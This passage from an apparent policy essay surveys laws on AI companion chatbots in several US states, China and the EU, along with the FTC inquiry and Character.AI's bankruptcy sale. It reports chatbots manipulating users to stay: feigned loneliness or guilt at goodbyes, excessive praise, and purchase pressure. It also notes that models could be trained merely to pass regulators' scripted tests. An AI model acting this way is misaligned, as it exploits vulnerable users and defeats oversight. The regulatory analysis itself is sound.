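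The law doesn't restrict attachment or the techniques that create it, but an earlier draft did. The July 2025 version would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025). It would also have required regular independent audits, with a public summary of the results, and reminders every three hours for adults as well as children.

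The ban on encouraging engagement was gone from the bill by early September. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an official analysis of the amended bill, records that late amendments also replaced the audits with self-reporting and dropped the reminders for adults. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support and warned that the weaker bill would give parents "a false sense of protection".

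The three-hour reminder will miss most heavy use. Character.AI's users averaged about two hours a day, so a typical minor would never see the reminder, even if they did all their chatting in one sitting. Neither would someone like the student, who opens the app 40 times a day for a minute each. The annual reports won't show dependence either, because they cover only suicide and self-harm. Even on those subjects, a rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the company had become better at noticing them.

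*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed another set of child-safety bills in September 2026, which include limits on chatbot sessions. AB 2023, a bill before the legislature that summer, would have gone much further than SB 243. The June version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), would have required companies to assess risks to children every year, limit notifications and time by default, and prevent "overly sycophantic responses" to children. Companies that didn't verify ages would have had to give most of these protections to everyone.

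The June version also restored independent audits. Auditors would report to the state attorney general, who would publish summaries and could give researchers access to more. Fines would be up to $15,000 for each intentional violation. A court would have to find 40,000 such violations to reach the $600 million in the two-company example, which is plausible for an app with millions of young users. But SB 243 lost its audit requirement in the last weeks before it passed, and later amendments may have removed AB 2023's too.

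### Other states, China and the European Union

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to remind users at least every three hours of continuing use that the companion isn't human. Unlike California's reminder, this one also goes to adults. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as one of the first laws on companion chatbots and California's SB 243 as the first with protections tailored to minors. Utah's 2025 law covers only mental-health chatbots and restricts advertising within their conversations.

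Several states' chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). Washington's House Bill 2225 comes closest to covering the behaviours in the farewell audit. It requires companies to take reasonable measures against manipulative engagement techniques aimed at minors. These include feigned loneliness or guilt when a user wants to leave, excessive praise meant to foster attachment, and requests for purchases that the chatbot presents as necessary to keep the relationship going. Oregon's Senate Bill 1546 sets similar limits for minors and lets injured users sue.

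In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that would bar providers of human-like interactive services from making it a design goal to replace social contact or induce dependence. Companies would also have to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of dependence, and let people leave without trying to keep them talking. A company operating in China should check which of these duties remain in the final measures and how they are worded.

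The European Union's AI Act has banned some forms of manipulation since February 2025. The ban covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in a way likely to cause significant harm, and techniques that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social situation. It applies whether distortion is the objective or the effect, so a company can't avoid liability just by denying intent. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual revenue. But a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and the experimental trials so far have found only small average effects.

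The European Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, aimed partly at addictive design. It can't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

### What an inspector could check

These rules regulate five different things, and some are much easier to verify than others.

| What the rule regulates | Example | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
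| Disclosure | Reminders every three hours in California and New York | A test account and a clock |
| Specific tactics | Washington's limit on feigned distress when a minor wants to leave | Scripted goodbyes from test accounts |
| Age limits | Restrictions on minors' open-ended chats | Test accounts that give false ages |
| Design goals | China's draft ban on designing for dependence | Plans, bonus terms and staff messages that show intent |
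| Outcomes | The EU's ban on manipulation that causes significant harm | Evidence of harm among users, and of what caused it |

An inspector could check the first two kinds of rule within days, without the company's help. Age limits are harder to check, because an inspector who finds one child's account that looks like an adult's learns little about how many others there are.

Rules on tactics can cover those a lab selected for unintentionally, if the rules apply to what the chatbot does regardless of why. But if a law bans only specific tactics, such as expressing distress, a lab that selects for retention will tend to end up with a chatbot that uses others, such as arousing the user's curiosity. Legislators could instead ban any attempt to prolong a conversation after the user has said goodbye, which is broader and just as easy to test.

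A regulator could enforce a rule against designing chatbots to foster dependence only if someone had written that goal down or was willing to testify about it. A lab that selected for dependence without intending to would still comply. A rule on outcomes could cover that lab, but the regulator would need something like the large randomized comparisons that only the lab can run.

A legislature could fill this gap by requiring labs above a certain size to state which metrics may count in favour of a launch, keep their experiment results, and let an auditor compare the two. The law would not have to define healthy attachment, and inspectors would not have to prove intent.

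### The Federal Trade Commission and deception law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on 11 September 2025. It ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from user engagement, develop and approve characters, and measure harm before and after launch. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Anthropic was not among them. Honest and complete answers would cover much of what an auditor needs to know about revenue and launches.

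The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone. Such studies can be slow, and after the FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, it didn't publish its report until September 2024. Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors within two months of receiving its order, but the earlier lawsuits may have influenced that decision more.

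Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so the FTC can also act against a company that breaks a public promise, even if no law required the promise. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. So when OpenAI writes that it does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, it takes on a legal risk that it would have avoided by saying nothing.

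The legal risk a company takes on by making such a statement depends on the wording. OpenAI's statement about time spent could still be true if the company selected models for how often people return. Anthropic's claim about Claude's "only incentive" is broader, but a court might dismiss it as sales talk. A statement such as "No version of our chatbot ships because it kept more of our most reliant users" would be much easier to enforce, because launch records could prove it false.

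In a typical deception case, the FTC first obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large fines only if the company violates that order. Facebook accepted an order about its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. Many state consumer laws allow fines for a first offence, so state attorneys general are an important part of enforcement.

In December 2025, attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Replika's maker. The Senate Judiciary Committee quotes their complaint that the companies' products use dark patterns (designs that steer people against their own interests), such as "manipulating users to increase retention". The letter is not a ruling, but the companies that received it would struggle to claim later that nobody had told them of the problem.

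Unfortunately, a company can best avoid liability under deception law by promising nothing. Requiring every lab by law to publish its launch metrics would remove that advantage, because each would have to make a statement that could turn out to be false.

### The sale of Character.AI

A company's own limits can disappear when it is sold. On 14 October 2026, two days after Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy, 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what conditions they would want any buyer to meet. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists them, including better age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chats, crisis safeguards, and a chance for users to delete their data before a sale. The states also wanted to stop a buyer from training models on users' chats beyond what those users had agreed to. They pointed out that the company's ban on open-ended chat for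 minors was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it.

At the end of October, the judge indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the bidding rules (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). The model contract the company then filed for buyers of the app contained none of the states' nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The court could still impose some of them when it approves a sale.

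Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as its first bidder for the app on 14 November, one day after that firm was formed. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, arguing that disclosure would expose the backer's investment strategy. The public can't tell how an app's owner expects to profit from it without knowing who the owner is.

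On 23 November, 42 attorneys general challenged the sale terms. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) explains that the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honour requests to delete data. The buyer would also receive the risk scores Character.AI had given to users it flagged. It could use these scores to protect vulnerable people or, if it were careless, to find the customers least able to leave.

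The attorneys general relied partly on Character.AI's promise in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". But bankruptcy law has a special safeguard for personal data that applies only if a company promised not to transfer it, and Bot Mutiny argues that Character.AI's policy contained no such promise. The policy's wording may therefore determine what happens to conversations from 21 million American accounts.

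The chatbots had promised more privacy than the privacy policy did, and few users probably compared the two. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, quotes one that posed as a therapist and told a tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me".

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a much higher bid. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denied selling data to a data buyer. It said users' information would move with the app so that they could keep their characters and chat histories, which matters to anyone attached to a character. It also promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18. That answers one of the states' main objections, but only for accounts the company knows belong to minors. The states had told the court that weak age checks from 2022 to 2025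 probably left many minors' accounts labelled as adult.

None of the conditions that Bot Mutiny lists would stop the new owner from choosing models because adults become attached to them. The limit on training comes closest, because it could exclude the most intimate chats, from which the next model could learn how to keep people using it.

### Objections and court rulings

Companies argue that a chatbot's words are speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects from government control. Courts have not settled this. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to proceed with her lawsuit against Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge wrote that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the question.

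Courts have blocked some limits on other products and allowed others. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children in 2011. In September 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's limits on addictive social media feeds for minors stand but blocked a rule about hiding the number of likes. A ban on chatbots saying "I'll miss you" is probably harder to defend than a limit on notifications, because it targets particular words. Courts could also block mandatory reports. In 2024, the same appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report on how they treat categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report which metrics a company uses to decide on a launch may be more likely to survive, because such a report is more factual and less political.

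Another objection is that adults should be free to choose their own attachments. This is a good argument against banning AI companions or capping everyone's hours, but not against requiring chatbots to let users leave when they say goodbye, because that rule only enforces a choice the user has already made. California's and Washington's limits on engagement cover only minors, so they leave adults free to choose but no longer help the student once she turns 18.

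TechNet, a trade group, complained that SB 243's central terms are vague, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview is meeting "a user's social needs". That's a reasonable question, and the abandoned ban on "encouraging increased engagement" was even vaguer, since a useful follow-up question can encourage engagement. Legislators could avoid much of this vagueness by defining a violation through a test. For example, a chatbot could be in violation if it tries to keep more than 1% of scripted users talking after they say goodbye. Companies would then train their models to pass the test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the scripts.

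TechNet also warned that private lawsuits would punish trivial faults, such as a glitch that stops one reminder from appearing. SB 243 partly addresses this concern by allowing only people who have suffered an injury to sue. TechNet would prefer that only the attorney general enforce the law. That would make enforcement more consistent, but users would then depend on one office having the time and will to act.

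Finally, fixed costs such as audits fall hardest on small firms, and a rule that only the largest companies can afford would protect them from competition. China's draft addresses this by requiring a safety assessment from services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. A legislature could set a similar threshold for audits but apply the ban on pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye to every company. A small companion app can be as manipulative as a large one, and testing it with a thousand scripted goodbyes costs very little.
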